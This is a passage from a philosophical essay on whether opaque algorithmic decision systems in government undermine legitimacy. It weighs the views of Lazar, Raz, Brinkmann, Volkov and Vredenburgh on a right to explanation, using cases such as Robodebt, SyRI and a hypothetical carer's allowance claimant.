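- It rests on reasons that fit those ends and link the law to the facts of the case.
- The people subject to it, and others with a stake in it, have access to those reasons.

A decision system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose the legislature created Ana's heating allowance for households below an income limit, and the agency decides claims with a model trained on past files. The model might meet the first condition if most of the money reached poor households. It would fail the second if it refused Ana because her file resembled those of applicants refused earlier, since resemblance is not a criterion in the statute. Publishing the whole model would help with the third condition, but the refusal would still lack a reason based on the statute.

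A model that only sorted the files, so that a clerk saw urgent claims first and then applied the income limit herself, might satisfy all three. The effect of using machine learning therefore depends largely on whether it replaces a decision that used to have accessible reasons, and on whether the clerk actually applies the limit or only confirms the model's suggestion.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* goes further and calls opacity "a legitimacy defect". It also says that legitimacy depends on whether those subject to power "can recognize it as rightfully exercised", a definition that makes the link between opacity and illegitimacy almost automatic. Someone who thinks a government's moral right to rule doesn't depend on what its citizens can recognise will want a separate argument for that link.

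### Lazar's three questions about power

Lazar's argument begins with the idea that one person has power over another if she can shape the other's prospects, options or beliefs and the other cannot do the same to her. People govern when they set, carry out and enforce an institution's norms. Governing power conflicts with three values, even when it is well meant. It threatens liberty by exposing people to the risk of wrongful interference. It undermines equality by placing some people above others who are their moral equals. It also limits collective self-determination by letting a few people decide for everyone.

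An important enough aim could outweigh these objections, but they would still leave something to regret. Lazar would rather remove the objections, which is why he asks *what* ends power serves, *how* its holders exercise it and *who* may hold it. A good answer to the first question does not make up for a bad answer to either of the others. He rejects the view that competence alone gives anyone a right to rule.

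His "how" question has several parts. Those in power must keep to a limited sphere and use no more power than their aims require. They must follow rules that people can know in advance, apply them consistently, and let a person who faces an adverse decision see the evidence and defend herself. Finally, somebody must be able to challenge them and, in the end, replace them. The answer to "who", at least for governing power, is whoever the community has authorised through democratic processes. If "legitimacy" covers both questions, his argument runs:

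1. High-stakes governing power is legitimate only if the people who authorise it can determine that it is.
2. They can determine this only if the powerful can explain how they make decisions and who makes them.
3. Opaque systems make such explanations harder or impossible to give.
4. To that extent, opaque systems undermine legitimacy.

### The secret state and the litter constables

To support the first premise, Lazar imagines a state that uses its power for good ends, but whose citizens could never discover whether it respects the limits on that power or whether the right people hold it. He thinks it is almost true by definition that this state falls short. This claim will persuade few people who doubt the premise, so his case depends mostly on his more specific arguments.

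Citizens cannot hold an official to a rule if they cannot tell when she breaks it, so accountability depends on publicity. Lazar also thinks that openness is one of the limits a community should set on power, because moral equals do not let some of their number govern them in ways they cannot see. He adds that social relations consist partly in how people understand them, so you do not have an equal relation with others if you have no way to tell whether they treat you as an equal. He grants that mistakenly believing you are treated as an inferior would not by itself destroy the relation. The two claims are consistent if an equal relation depends on whether you could find out how others treat you, since a mistaken person may still be able to discover the truth.

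In other arguments, about who holds power, Lazar compares democratic authorisation with consent. Both make it permissible for someone to do what would otherwise be wrong. Consent is doubtful if a person does not know what she is agreeing to, and he thinks the same is true of authorising people to rule in secret. Consent often has to be visible to others as well. If you lend a friend your car while you are abroad, a neighbour who sees your friend drive off has reason to stop him, unless you have told the neighbour or given your friend the keys. People can also withdraw consent, but they can do so effectively only if they know it is still in force.

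Lazar's other example is a town that decides to appoint a hundred litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. If you could confirm her appointment, her order would give you some reason to obey and bystanders a reason not to interfere. But neither she nor anybody else can prove it. Lazar concludes that the town tried and failed to give the constables authority.

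The example of the town has limited bearing on algorithms, because a badge and a public register would solve the town's problem without anyone explaining how the constables decide whom to fine. Wysocki knew who had dismissed her and under what powers, and her complaint concerned how the district used them. The comparison with consent does address how decisions are made, since voters who have no idea how officials decide do not know what they are authorising. But it does not establish how much voters must know, because a patient can give valid consent to an operation without learning how the surgeon will tie each stitch.

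### Who has a claim to an explanation

Vredenburgh argues for an individual's right to an explanation. Lazar regards his argument as complementary, because he thinks officials owe explanations first to the political community. If an official with no authority to decide the matter refuses a permit that the law does forbid, the applicant may have little to complain about, since she had no claim to the permit, although the official may have infringed her procedural rights. Lazar thinks everyone else clearly has a complaint, because they have a right to decide who exercises power among them and how.

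Officials need not send everyone an account of every decision, as long as they can supply one, or the materials for one, when the community asks. An explanation may cover a decision system as a whole, especially if each decision matters little to the individual but the total effect is large. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to understand it, but Lazar does not expect governments to tailor explanations to each person's abilities, since he thinks citizenship requires some effort.

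Governments often say that people would cheat a system if they knew how it worked, and Lazar accepts that this can be a reason to keep the details from the people it assesses. But officials can still explain the system to the community's representatives. He compares this with the armed forces, which should not tell an enemy how they choose targets but should tell the elected representatives who oversee them, in a secure setting. The Dutch government's defence of SyRI looks weak by this standard, because its fear that fraudsters would adapt might have justified hiding the risk indicators from benefit claimants but does not explain why judges could not examine them.

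However, an explanation to representatives is only as good as what officials tell them. The Robodebt proposal that went to the Australian cabinet did not mention averaging, so ministers outside the responsible department could have read it carefully and still missed the problem. Citizens also need some way to tell whether their representatives have looked into a system or only received a presentation about it, because otherwise they have to trust their representatives as blindly as they would have trusted the agency.

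Satisfying the community's claim to understand a system can also do little for the people subject to its decisions. A committee of Washington's council could have learned everything about IMPACT while no teacher gained the means to check her own score. Lazar accounts for such teachers, because his standards for the use of power include a chance to see the evidence and mount a defence. But their complaint then depends on that standard of fair procedure, and the community's claim adds little to it.

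### What officials must be able to explain

Lazar works out what each part of legitimacy requires people to know about a decision system:

| What people need to know | What it allows them to check |
|---|---|
| The rules that the system applies, and any changes made to fit them into software | Whether these are public, defensible rules that the agency may use |
| The evidence, including the data from which a model learned | Whether it is proper evidence for this kind of decision |
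| Whether the result would change if an irrelevant feature, such as race, were different | Whether the agency treats like cases alike |
| How easily the result would change with slightly different data or an equally good model | Whether a correct result is more than luck |
| Which features count, and how much | Whether the decision rests on the right reasons |
| What each person contributed to the outcome | Who should answer for it |
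| The chain of authorisation from the decision back to the voters | Whether an official or contractor had the right to decide |
| The value judgements built into the design | Whether the community wants to act on them |

Some of these checks are hard to carry out. A model that isn't given an applicant's race may still infer it from her address and shopping. Race also affects so much of a person's life that it may make little sense to compare her with an otherwise identical applicant of another race. Lazar therefore treats the comparison as useful but not conclusive evidence of discrimination.

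The check on stability addresses cases where engineers choose arbitrarily among models that perform about equally well overall but give different results for particular people. Whether a person is accepted or refused can then depend on which model the engineers happened to choose, and the models' overall accuracy would not reveal this. Lazar argues that people are secure only if officials would still have reached the right result had small details, such as the choice of model, been different.

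Several items concern people and institutions more than software. Governments have left much of online copyright enforcement to private platforms, which are usually immune from liability if they promptly remove pirated material. The platforms tend to remove too much because this lowers their risk. Lazar thinks they are rewriting copyright law without authorisation and that an explanation should reveal this. Washington's school district would likewise have to show which choices about measuring teachers it made and which it left to Mathematica. It would also have to state its rule for turning percentile ranks into scores, which the National Research Council's reviewers could not find.

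Lazar says that publicity does not require a technical account of how an inscrutable model works inside, which limits the scope of the third premise. A learned model that nobody can interpret may meet his standards better than a simple program does, if the agency documents the model's data, tests its results and names the people responsible. Idaho's care formula, for example, was simple, but nobody outside the department could check the data behind it.

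But Lazar still thinks inscrutability does harm. He compares someone who follows a horoscope in every decision and happens to do well with someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The second person is more self-determining. By analogy, a community gives up some control over its affairs when it relies on models that even AI scientists cannot really understand. The fifth row of the table is also hard to complete for such a model, because it requires knowing which features count. Lazar responds that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an agency that supplies most of these explanations can be much more legitimate than one that supplies none, even if some loss remains.

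### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory of authority appears easier to reconcile with opaque systems. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities are legitimate when they help people do what they already have reason to do. First, following the authority's directives must help people act on their own reasons better than trying to work out what to do for themselves would. Second, the matter must be one on which acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.

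Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, explains the first condition with a medical example. Andy is ill and knows nothing about drugs, so he is more likely to take the right one if he follows his doctor, Eboo. Dave is also ill, but he is a doctor and may know slightly more than Eboo about the disease. He might still do better to follow Eboo if worry about his own health clouds his judgement. On this account, authority varies from person to person. Once someone has authority over a person, their orders replace some of the reasons that person would otherwise have weighed, much as a court's judgment replaces the parties' arguments.

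A government can acquire authority without explaining itself, merely by settling a question on which people need to coordinate, such as which side of the road to drive on. If it chooses left, drivers have a duty to keep left even if nobody remembers the reason for the choice.

Suppose a fisheries agency closes fishing grounds based on a machine-learning model that nobody can interpret. The fishers already have a reason to let stocks recover. If they preserve more fish by obeying the closures than by relying on their own judgement, the agency meets the first condition, even though the model is opaque. A fisher who knows one bay exceptionally well might not be bound by a closure there, but the others would be.

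Raz requires that an authority be knowable as well as reliable. According to Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, he holds that subjects must be able to know through reasonable inquiry that the authority meets both conditions. Otherwise they would follow a good authority only by luck. This is a publicity requirement, but it differs from Lazar's in what people must be able to find out. The fishers could learn from surveys that stocks recover where the agency orders closures and shrink where boats decide for themselves. They would have good grounds for obeying, although nobody could tell them why the model had closed this bay in this month. Raz could accept a modified form of Lazar's first premise and reject the second.

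Placani doubts that subjects can know what Raz requires. She points out that a person can accept a claim, by acting as if it were true, without believing it. A fisher who does better by obeying the agency has a reason to treat it as legitimate, but in her view this is no evidence that it is legitimate. A defender of Raz can answer that, in the normal case, meeting the two conditions is what makes an authority legitimate, so the fisher has no further fact to discover. Placani also argues that people may be unable to compare the benefit of acting well with the value of deciding for themselves, and that it is often vague whether an authority has improved their conduct.

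The lack of an independent way to check results is the most serious problem for opaque systems. Biologists can estimate how many fish there are, but a school district has no comparable measure of good teaching against which to test its scores, and if it had one, it would not need the scores. Without such a check, a system's record cannot take the place of an explanation, because nobody can tell whether the record is good.

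Raz's account also applies more naturally to orders than to other uses of power. Wysocki complained that the district had taken away her job, not that it had given her an order she had no duty to obey. Hershovitz notes that Raz sees employing people as something governments must justify but not as an exercise of authority. Refusing a benefit is similar, since the agency withholds money without ordering the applicant to do anything.

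Other critics think Raz leaves out what is distinctive about democracy. Hershovitz argues that the normal justification thesis, Raz's name for the first condition, is an inadequate test of a democratic government's legitimacy. Rondel, in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, holds that a full account must include the moral quality of democratic procedures apart from their results. A dictator could run the fisheries agency's model, publish the same surveys and save just as many fish. Anyone who thinks the fishers would lack something under the dictator needs a condition that Raz's theory does not contain, and Lazar's "who" question is one candidate.

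### Legitimacy that nobody can detect

Brinkmann argues that good theories of legitimacy sometimes have implications that ordinary people cannot discover. He therefore rejects the assumption that people must be able to tell whether a government is legitimate, though he discusses a case that seems to support it. Anthony's country conscripts him to fight in a just war, but only top politicians and diplomats know why it is just, and they keep the reasons secret. Anthony will find no evidence that the war is justified, however hard he looks. Brinkmann agrees that forcing him to fight seems troubling, to say the least.

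Brinkmann's more direct argument starts from the premises that extreme injustice makes a government or an institution illegitimate and that people cannot always detect such injustice. He illustrates the second premise with Smith, a working-class student of colour at an elite college. Smith's tutors judge him more harshly than his classmates and help him less, other students belittle him, and he drops out. Everyone, including Smith, concludes that he lacked talent. The dean sees only strict teachers and harmless jokes, and may be incapable of seeing anything else. Brinkmann adds that some injustices appear only in statistics, and that many members of past societies built on slavery or class rule were in no position to recognise what was wrong with those societies.

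He also draws on how critics use the idea of legitimacy. Feminists, Marxists and conservatives can all call an existing order illegitimate. That order partly determines what people can see, and it may have taught them to regard it as natural. If an order's legitimacy depended only on what people could discover about it, critics could not condemn a system that had hidden its faults from everyone who lived under it.

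Brinkmann considers the reply that people call a government legitimate to settle what they should do, which works only if they know whether it is legitimate. The philosopher Fabienne Peter defends a view of this kind. Brinkmann answers that legitimacy may have more than one role, just as a university grade both records merit and encourages students, and that one of its roles is to support criticism. He also doubts that governments need citizens to see them as legitimate to function, because many people obey from habit, self-interest or fear.

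These arguments weaken Lazar's premise less than they seem to. Brinkmann calls legitimacy transparent only if people can recognise both its presence and its absence. His direct argument is against the second condition, because it concerns illegitimate institutions whose faults nobody can see. Lazar needs only the first, because he claims that people must be able to verify legitimate power, which is compatible with the existence of illegitimate power that deceives everyone. If a scoring system secretly and gravely discriminates against a minority, Lazar and Brinkmann can agree that it is illegitimate, whether or not anybody finds out.

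The first half is also open to doubt. To know that a scoring system is legitimate, people must be able to rule out that it is gravely unjust. If a gravely unjust system could pass every check available to them, people living under a fair system cannot know that it is fair. Lazar would then have to count the fair system as less than fully legitimate, through no fault of its operators. Taken strictly, his premise might imply that no government has ever been fully legitimate.

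The scope of this worry depends on what people can feasibly find out, and institutions can change that. Smith's college could compare the marks that tutors give to anonymous and named essays. An agency can run its program on thousands of invented applicants and publish the results by group, a test that would be impractical with clerks. Citizens who can't do the analysis themselves can read a short report of it. But auditors find only the injustices they know how to look for. If a whole society fails to recognize that some group has a claim to equal treatment, its auditors will not count that group separately.

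A weaker claim is that governments should make legitimacy as visible as possible. Brinkmann objects to a similar proposal, that philosophers should prefer whichever theory of legitimacy is easiest to apply, because it would favour crude theories over better ones. The objection does not apply to Lazar, who asks governments to disclose more without asking anyone to adopt a simpler theory.

### Opacity and the wrongs that follow from it

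Volkov (2025) gives a different reply to Danaher in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*. He accepts that opacity can make rule by algorithm illegitimate, but not by itself. He argues that opaque government is illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public.

The court cases fit this view fairly well. The Houston judge objected to secret scores because teachers could not find mistakes in them, and the Hague court objected to SyRI because it interfered with private life without adequate safeguards. By contrast, nobody's rights suffer if a city uses an inscrutable program to time its traffic lights, as long as the traffic flows. Lazar would not object to the traffic lights either, since his requirement applies only when the stakes are high.

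Lazar and Volkov disagree about a system that is opaque and important but does nothing else wrong. Suppose a secret program allocates social housing lawfully, treats like cases alike and makes no errors. Lazar would say that its opacity still matters, because the community cannot know that the program works this way. Volkov would require a critic to name a right or an obligation that the housing authority has violated. The critic might reply that citizens have a right to check how officials use their power. Opacity would violate that right directly, so Lazar and Volkov would then disagree mainly about whether the right exists.

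Volkov also makes the more surprising claim that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these rights and obligations in the relevant way. The standards that philosophers apply to human rulers therefore have less force against algorithms, and anyone who believes rule by algorithm is illegitimate must find new grounds for saying so. This would be a real difficulty in a state where an algorithm oversaw the government and no person remained in charge.

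Present-day agencies are not in that position. A program cannot have obligations to Wysocki, but the school district that dismissed her did, and it still had them after paying a contractor to calculate her score. However, using the contractor meant that the district lost some of the knowledge it needed to meet those obligations.

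## The individual's moral right to an explanation

On Volkov's account, critics of opaque government still have to name a right that it violates. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations from certain institutions that make decisions about them, regardless of what officials owe the community as a whole. Such a right can exist even where no statute recognises it.

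### Josef K.

Vredenburgh opens with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. On Josef K.'s thirtieth birthday, two police officers arrest him without knowing why. Their inspector does not know the charge either, and tells K. to go about his life and report to a hearing. K. never learns what crime the court thinks he committed or how the court works, and the authorities execute him on the eve of his next birthday.

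The ending of Kafka's *The Trial* feels both arbitrary and inevitable, and Vredenburgh attributes both impressions to opacity. K.'s punishment is arbitrary because he could not have followed rules that nobody would tell him. It is inevitable because he cannot show his innocence without knowing the charge. He also had no say in the rules.

K. lacks what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, the abilities to put one's interests and values to those who make the rules, to plan one's conduct to meet existing rules, and to get mistaken or unfair decisions corrected. These abilities support one another. For example, a student has little reason to spend three years qualifying for a licence if her application could be rejected because of a clerical error that nobody would correct.

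The argument does not depend on computers, and none appear in the novel. Vredenburgh thinks a bureaucracy staffed entirely by people can be opaque in much the same way as an algorithm, and that its members then owe the same explanations.

### From an interest to a right

People have many interests that give them no rights. Vredenburgh takes her test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who understands rights as limits on the discretion of those who make decisions. On her account, a limit amounts to a right if it meets three conditions:

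- It protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat.
- It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
- Its cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it.

Vredenburgh thinks informed self-advocacy is important in hierarchies that people cannot leave. Hierarchy matters partly because those at the top can impose duties and penalties on others, and partly because people in different positions know different things. In a benefits agency, the policy office knows why a rule exists, the caseworkers know how they apply it, and the claimant knows her own circumstances. The inability to leave matters because people who dislike how a tax authority treats them cannot switch to another, as they could with a chess club. Vredenburgh also counts some private institutions as non-voluntary, because they distribute goods that people can hardly do without,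 such as credit.

Vredenburgh's argument about legitimacy starts from the widely accepted view that a state may punish people only if they had the opportunity to obey the law. She extends this to other exercises of power over people who cannot leave, arguing that they must be able to follow the institution's rules and correct its mistakes. The extension is open to question, since refusing someone a grant is not a punishment and implies no blame. But if applicants compete for a scarce benefit and only some know how to qualify, the others may lose for a reason unrelated to the merits of their claims. Vredenburgh considers that unfair even though nobody has punished them.

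### Rules, reasons and free experts

If officials could choose when to explain, people would still depend on their goodwill. Vredenburgh therefore argues for a *claim right*, which gives decision-makers a duty to explain. The explanation they owe depends on why people need the information.

To influence a rule or contest its use, people need a *rule-based normative explanation*, which states the rule and the main reasons for it or for applying it to the case. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, invited the public to comment on repealing its net neutrality rules. If it had asked only whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally, many people would not have understood the question or known what to consider. When an agency states its proposal and its reasons, people have something to agree or disagree with.

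To plan, people need a *rule-based causal explanation*, which tells them what generally brings about the result that the rules reward. For example, a lender that wants borrowers who repay would tell applicants what makes people more likely to repay and which of these things its scoring system favours. It would not have to trace how the system reached one person's score. Vredenburgh sees an advantage in this, because applicants who know what causes repayment can become better borrowers, whereas those who know only what the lender measures may improve just the measurement.

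One objection is that people who suspect unfair treatment need evidence of it, which may be easier to provide than an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. All of them had used personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal agency that handles it. The evidence was enough for this, though Behm never got an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns only that she scored red is unlikely to know what the test is meant to predict, or whether it does so.

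The right has limits, because the burden of meeting it must be tolerable. Decision-makers do not have to disclose their private motives or the details of the program's code, or give each person tailored advice. Tailored advice would require an agency to collect far more data about everyone and to record every step of every decision. A general description of the rules is easier to provide, but many people could not use it without help, so Vredenburgh adds a right to free experts and advocates. Her example comes from Indiana, which tried out automated processing of welfare claims. People received refusals citing "failure to cooperate". A state senator said that they could previously have called their caseworker and found out which document or signature was missing. An expert who hears from many claimants can also notice patterns that no single claimant would see.

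Vredenburgh cites the Australian debt notices as evidence that a general description of a rule can be enough. Once people knew that the government averaged yearly income, they could see why their own debts were wrong. The example suits her argument unusually well because the flaw was in the rule and affected everyone with irregular pay. A description of the rule would help much less if the rule were sound and the agency had one person's date of birth wrong.

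Vredenburgh says that explanations of algorithms are "both possible and cheap", since computer scientists can build a simple model that imitates a complex one. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that the prevailing methods of explanation often cannot guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgments of blame. If they are right, respecting the right to an explanation requires a greater sacrifice than Vredenburgh assumes, because some agencies would have to give up a more accurate model.

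She accepts that consequence in some cases. When a decision concerns harms or entitlements and the stakes are high, the right rules out a system whose rules people have no chance to understand. When an institution distributes benefits such as jobs, rougher explanations may be enough if all applicants are equally well placed to use them. When little is at stake, the right does not apply. Many accounts make the right depend on stakes in this way, as Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) note in *Algorithmic decision-making*. But the same decision can have different stakes for different people. Losing €40 a month annoys one household and leaves another with unpaid bills. An agency that sends both the same letter cannot easily tell which household is which.

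### Planning around unknown criteria

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) defends explanation on the basis of autonomy, people's ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. He considers a system opaque to people to the extent that they cannot grasp what causes its results. Knowing a cause means knowing what would change the result. If better references would have got you a job, your poor references explain why you did not get it. Without that explanation, you do not know what to improve to influence the next decision.

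He imagines that all applications for government jobs go through a program called GOV-1, which selects better candidates than any team of people or any other software. Applicants can ask for a different system to reconsider their case, the government is accountable for mistakes, and people trust it. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who hopes to work for the government cannot tell whether to aim for higher grades or go abroad on an exchange, or how much of her family life or friendships to give up for either.

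The usual complaints about opaque systems do not apply in this example, because GOV-1 is accurate and fair, and people can appeal. Yet the student still does not know what to study. Outside auditors could confirm that GOV-1 does not discriminate, but that would not help her choose. Vaassen adds that people are less responsible for failing to reach a goal if they had no way to learn how to reach it.

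The student needs to know the patterns in GOV-1's decisions that hold in most circumstances, such as that it almost never selects anyone without a degree. A list of which parts of the network became active would be accurate but useless to her, as would a factor that slightly raises the chances of one narrow group of applicants. She also needs to know the general patterns before she chooses her courses, because an explanation attached to a rejection letter five years later would come too late for most of her plans. The argument from autonomy therefore supports publishing criteria in advance at least as strongly as it supports explaining decisions afterwards.

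Advice about what to change can also reduce people's control over their lives. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, imagines a child protection program that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as moving house or getting mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. The advice would make them more able to keep their child, but it would also give the state power over how they live. Vredenburgh's normative explanations would help, because parents who know the reasons for a requirement can argue that it is a bad one.

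In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that people need information to interpret their situation and decide what to think of it, as well as to act on their goals. A man who wrongly believes that he lost a job because of his age may come to see himself and his prospects differently, even if he never applies for another. Rubel and colleagues think people have a claim to information that would help them understand their lives, but that other considerations can defeat this claim.

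### What officials owe beyond an explanation

Someone can receive a good explanation and still complain that nobody gave her case proper thought. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, and that they sometimes breach these duties when they use automated systems. The duties concern both what decision-makers come to believe about a person and how they act on those beliefs.

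A parole board might refuse to release a prisoner because his risk score is high. If no member can tell what the score is based on, the board does not know whether it has considered anything relevant to his release. An accurate explanation a week later might help him appeal, but the board would still have decided without knowing what it was relying on.

On this view, it matters that the system is opaque to the officials who use it, whereas Vredenburgh and Vaassen mainly worry about the person affected. So a board that understood a prisoner's score and weighed it carefully, but told him nothing, might have considered him properly while leaving him in Josef K.'s position. The duty is harder to interpret in mass administration. An agency that handles tens of thousands of claims a year cannot have a senior official think about each one, so most of the consideration would have to go into choosing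 the criteria and checking that the program applies them.

### The case against a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. They distinguish several versions of the right and focus on the most plausible and popular ones. In their view, each version is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what its defenders want.

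The most familiar version is a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. But a claimant mostly wants the correct decision. An appeal body that hears her case afresh can reach that decision whether or not anyone explains the original refusal, and compensation can make up for the months she went without money, so an explanation seems superfluous. If a machine-learning model refused her, a true explanation may not be available, and a right to one would then be impossible for any agency to fulfil.

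Another version rests on public reason, the view that state power must be justified by considerations all reasonable citizens could accept. A government can offer such considerations for a benefits law, and for using a particular program to apply it, without describing how the program works, so an explanation of the program might add nothing to the justification. A stricter reading would require every step in the model's calculation to be an acceptable reason. A model that weighs millions of statistical relations has no such steps, so it could not meet this requirement.

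The remaining version is a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole decision system. Such an explanation is possible, and people might want one to find out whether the system discriminates or wastes money. But an auditor who compares results across groups can discover both, probably more reliably than a citizen who reads a general description. This objection is weaker against Vredenburgh's own use of general explanations, because people cannot use an audit of results to learn what a rule requires of them or to dispute the reasons for it.

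A practical difficulty adds to these doubts. *Enslaving the Algorithm (2018)* warns that a right to an explanation puts the burden of challenging bad decisions on individuals. Very few people have ever used their legal right to see the data that organisations hold about them, and fewer still would probably ask for explanations. Those who did would often get them too late to benefit. Vredenburgh's free experts would reduce the burden, but only for people who contact them.

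Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for others in similar areas of social and natural science policy. Vaassen cites Alex John London's point that many common medical treatments work through mechanisms that nobody fully understands. If trials are enough to justify approving a drug, it is unclear why a good record would not be enough to justify using an algorithm in a benefits program.

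Part of the answer is that Vredenburgh and Vaassen apply their arguments to human decision-makers as well as algorithms. Vaassen notes that a hiring committee can say a candidate's references were unconvincing without describing what happened in its members' brains, and he asks for similarly useful information about algorithms. In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh go further and defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms in some situations. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because a patient can usually refuse a drug and doctors can observe whether she recovers, whereas a claimant cannot opt out of a decision to reject her claim, and nobody may ever find out that it was wrong.

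### Rosa's allowance

Suppose Rosa claims a carer's allowance, which is only for people who care for someone at home. She looks after her father at home, but earlier in the year he spent six weeks in a care home after a fall. The care home registered him as a resident, and nobody changed the entry when he left. The agency's program refuses Rosa's claim because the register still lists him as living there. The agency tells her by letter that she does not meet the conditions.

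A routine audit would pass this decision. The auditor compares the file with the rules, and the file lists Rosa's father as living in a care home, so the refusal looks correct. Rosa would spot the mistake as soon as she learned what was in the file. People often know things about their own cases that no auditor does, as Sarah Wysocki did about her pupils' former school.

Rosa can appeal, but she cannot tell which condition the agency thinks she fails. The allowance also has conditions on her earnings, her age and the hours of care she provides. She may conclude that she earns slightly too much and give up, even though a fresh hearing would give her the right result. Vredenburgh argues that appeals in general are of no use to people who do not know whether they should appeal.

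However, a general description of the rules would tell Rosa only that she ought to qualify, not that the agency has the wrong address for her father. On a generous reading, Vredenburgh's right to an explanation protects Rosa, because normative explanations can include why a rule applies to a particular case, and a free caseworker could look up the entry. On a narrow reading, which stresses that officials owe only high-level descriptions, it does not. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) makes a similar criticism of proposals to publish only a system's goals, its performance and the checks on it. People could use this information to challenge the system as a whole, but a system that is acceptable overall can still make mistakes in individual decisions.

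Karlan and Kugelberg anticipate cases like Rosa's. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think these cases are "too rare and scattered" to support anything as weighty as a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because undetected mistakes are not counted. In Idaho, staff raised most of the care budgets they reconsidered, but those budgets had been contested, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary agency. Rarity may also be the wrong test, because Vredenburgh requires that the interest be widespread, and everyone who claims a benefit has an interest in being able to correct a mistake.

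Such mistakes are scattered, which is a reason for the right as well as against it. Suppose the agency decides 40,000 claims a year and gets 200 of them wrong because of a false entry. If auditors improved their method by telephoning a random sample of 400 claimants, they should expect to find about two of the 200 mistakes. If both came from the same fault in the register, the agency could correct that fault and help everyone it affected. But if one came from an old address and the other from a typing error, the audit would help two people and leave 198 with the wrong result, although each of them could have found the mistake herself with an explanation.

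An opponent of the right could reply that Rosa needs the data rather than an explanation. The agency could show all claimants the entries it holds and invite corrections before it decides, which would have caught the mistake earlier. This would work well for a decision based on four or five conditions, but if a learned model used 300 pieces of information, Rosa would have to check them all and might overlook an error that seemed trivial. An explanation that cited her father's address would direct her to the error. The explanation would also have to be complete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) warns that an applicant told only one of three reasons for a refusal may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again, losing more time and money.

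Rubel and colleagues describe two real cases that resemble Rosa's and show how explanation and correction can occur separately. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. A screening company told the apartment manager that Mikhail had a disqualifying criminal record but not what was in it, and the manager turned him away. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, but Arroyo could not contest the record without knowing what it contained.

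Catherine Taylor of Arkansas had more information but still could not solve her problem. When the Red Cross turned her down for a job, she learned that her background report contained a drug charge against another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. The company that produced the report said it could not alter its sources. Another company, which checked her for federal housing assistance, repeated the Illinois charges and added some against a Chantel Taylor in Florida. A third company had a policy of not changing records that people reported as inaccurate.

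*Beyond Explanation* (2026) draws the same distinction between understanding a decision and being able to challenge it. A person refused a loan may know the stated reason but be unable to verify the data, test whether a change would alter the result or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Arroyo's case supports a right to an explanation, and Taylor's supports a further duty to correct the record. Vredenburgh can accept both, because she regards explanation as one of several rights that protect informed self-advocacy and depend on one another to be effective.

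### One claimant or the whole agency

If Rosa has a right to an explanation, the agency wrongs her by not giving her one, but it does not necessarily lose its right to run the allowance. If an officer searches one flat without a warrant, he wrongs the tenant, but the police keep their authority to investigate crimes. Likewise, if a clerk forgot to enclose the page of reasons with Rosa's letter, the agency could send it, reopen her claim and pay what it owes her.

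The position changes if the agency's program leaves every claimant without a way to find and contest mistakes. Vredenburgh describes an interest in having an ability, which people can lack without ever needing to use it. Claimants whom the program pays correctly would be as badly placed as Rosa if it made a mistake about them next year. Vredenburgh holds that an institution people cannot leave exercises power legitimately only if they can follow its rules and correct its mistakes. On that principle, running the allowance this way would be illegitimate, although the state could still have the right to run it another way.

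Suppose the agency also orders Rosa to repay €2,100 that it paid her before the refusal. It now claims the authority to impose a duty on her and the power to enforce it. If the register had been right and she had received money she was not entitled to, she might owe it whether or not anyone explained the demand. Her duty would then come from the overpayment, not the agency's order. On Vredenburgh's principle, however, the agency would have no right to take the money from her bank account before she could find out why it thought she owed it.

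Under this principle, legitimacy depends on whether people can comply with rules and correct mistakes, and explanation matters because they usually need it to do so. This is weaker than the first premise of the argument from opacity, under which an authority must always be able to explain its decisions. It also allows Karlan and Kugelberg's alternatives, if these give people the same abilities. An agency that published its rules and automatically gave every refused claimant a fresh hearing might satisfy the principle without explaining any of its program's results. But the official at Rosa's hearing would probably start by asking why her father was living in a care home, which would give Rosa most of the explanation she needed.

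## Justification and accuracy as substitutes for explanation

Suppose the agency that refused Rosa's claim had used a learned model that nobody could interpret. The agency could not have explained the refusal, but it could have argued that the model was a fair way to run the allowance, or that the model made fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced. If such a defence is good enough, an authority can have the right to make decisions it cannot explain, and the first premise of the argument from opacity is false.

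### Reasons that all citizens could accept

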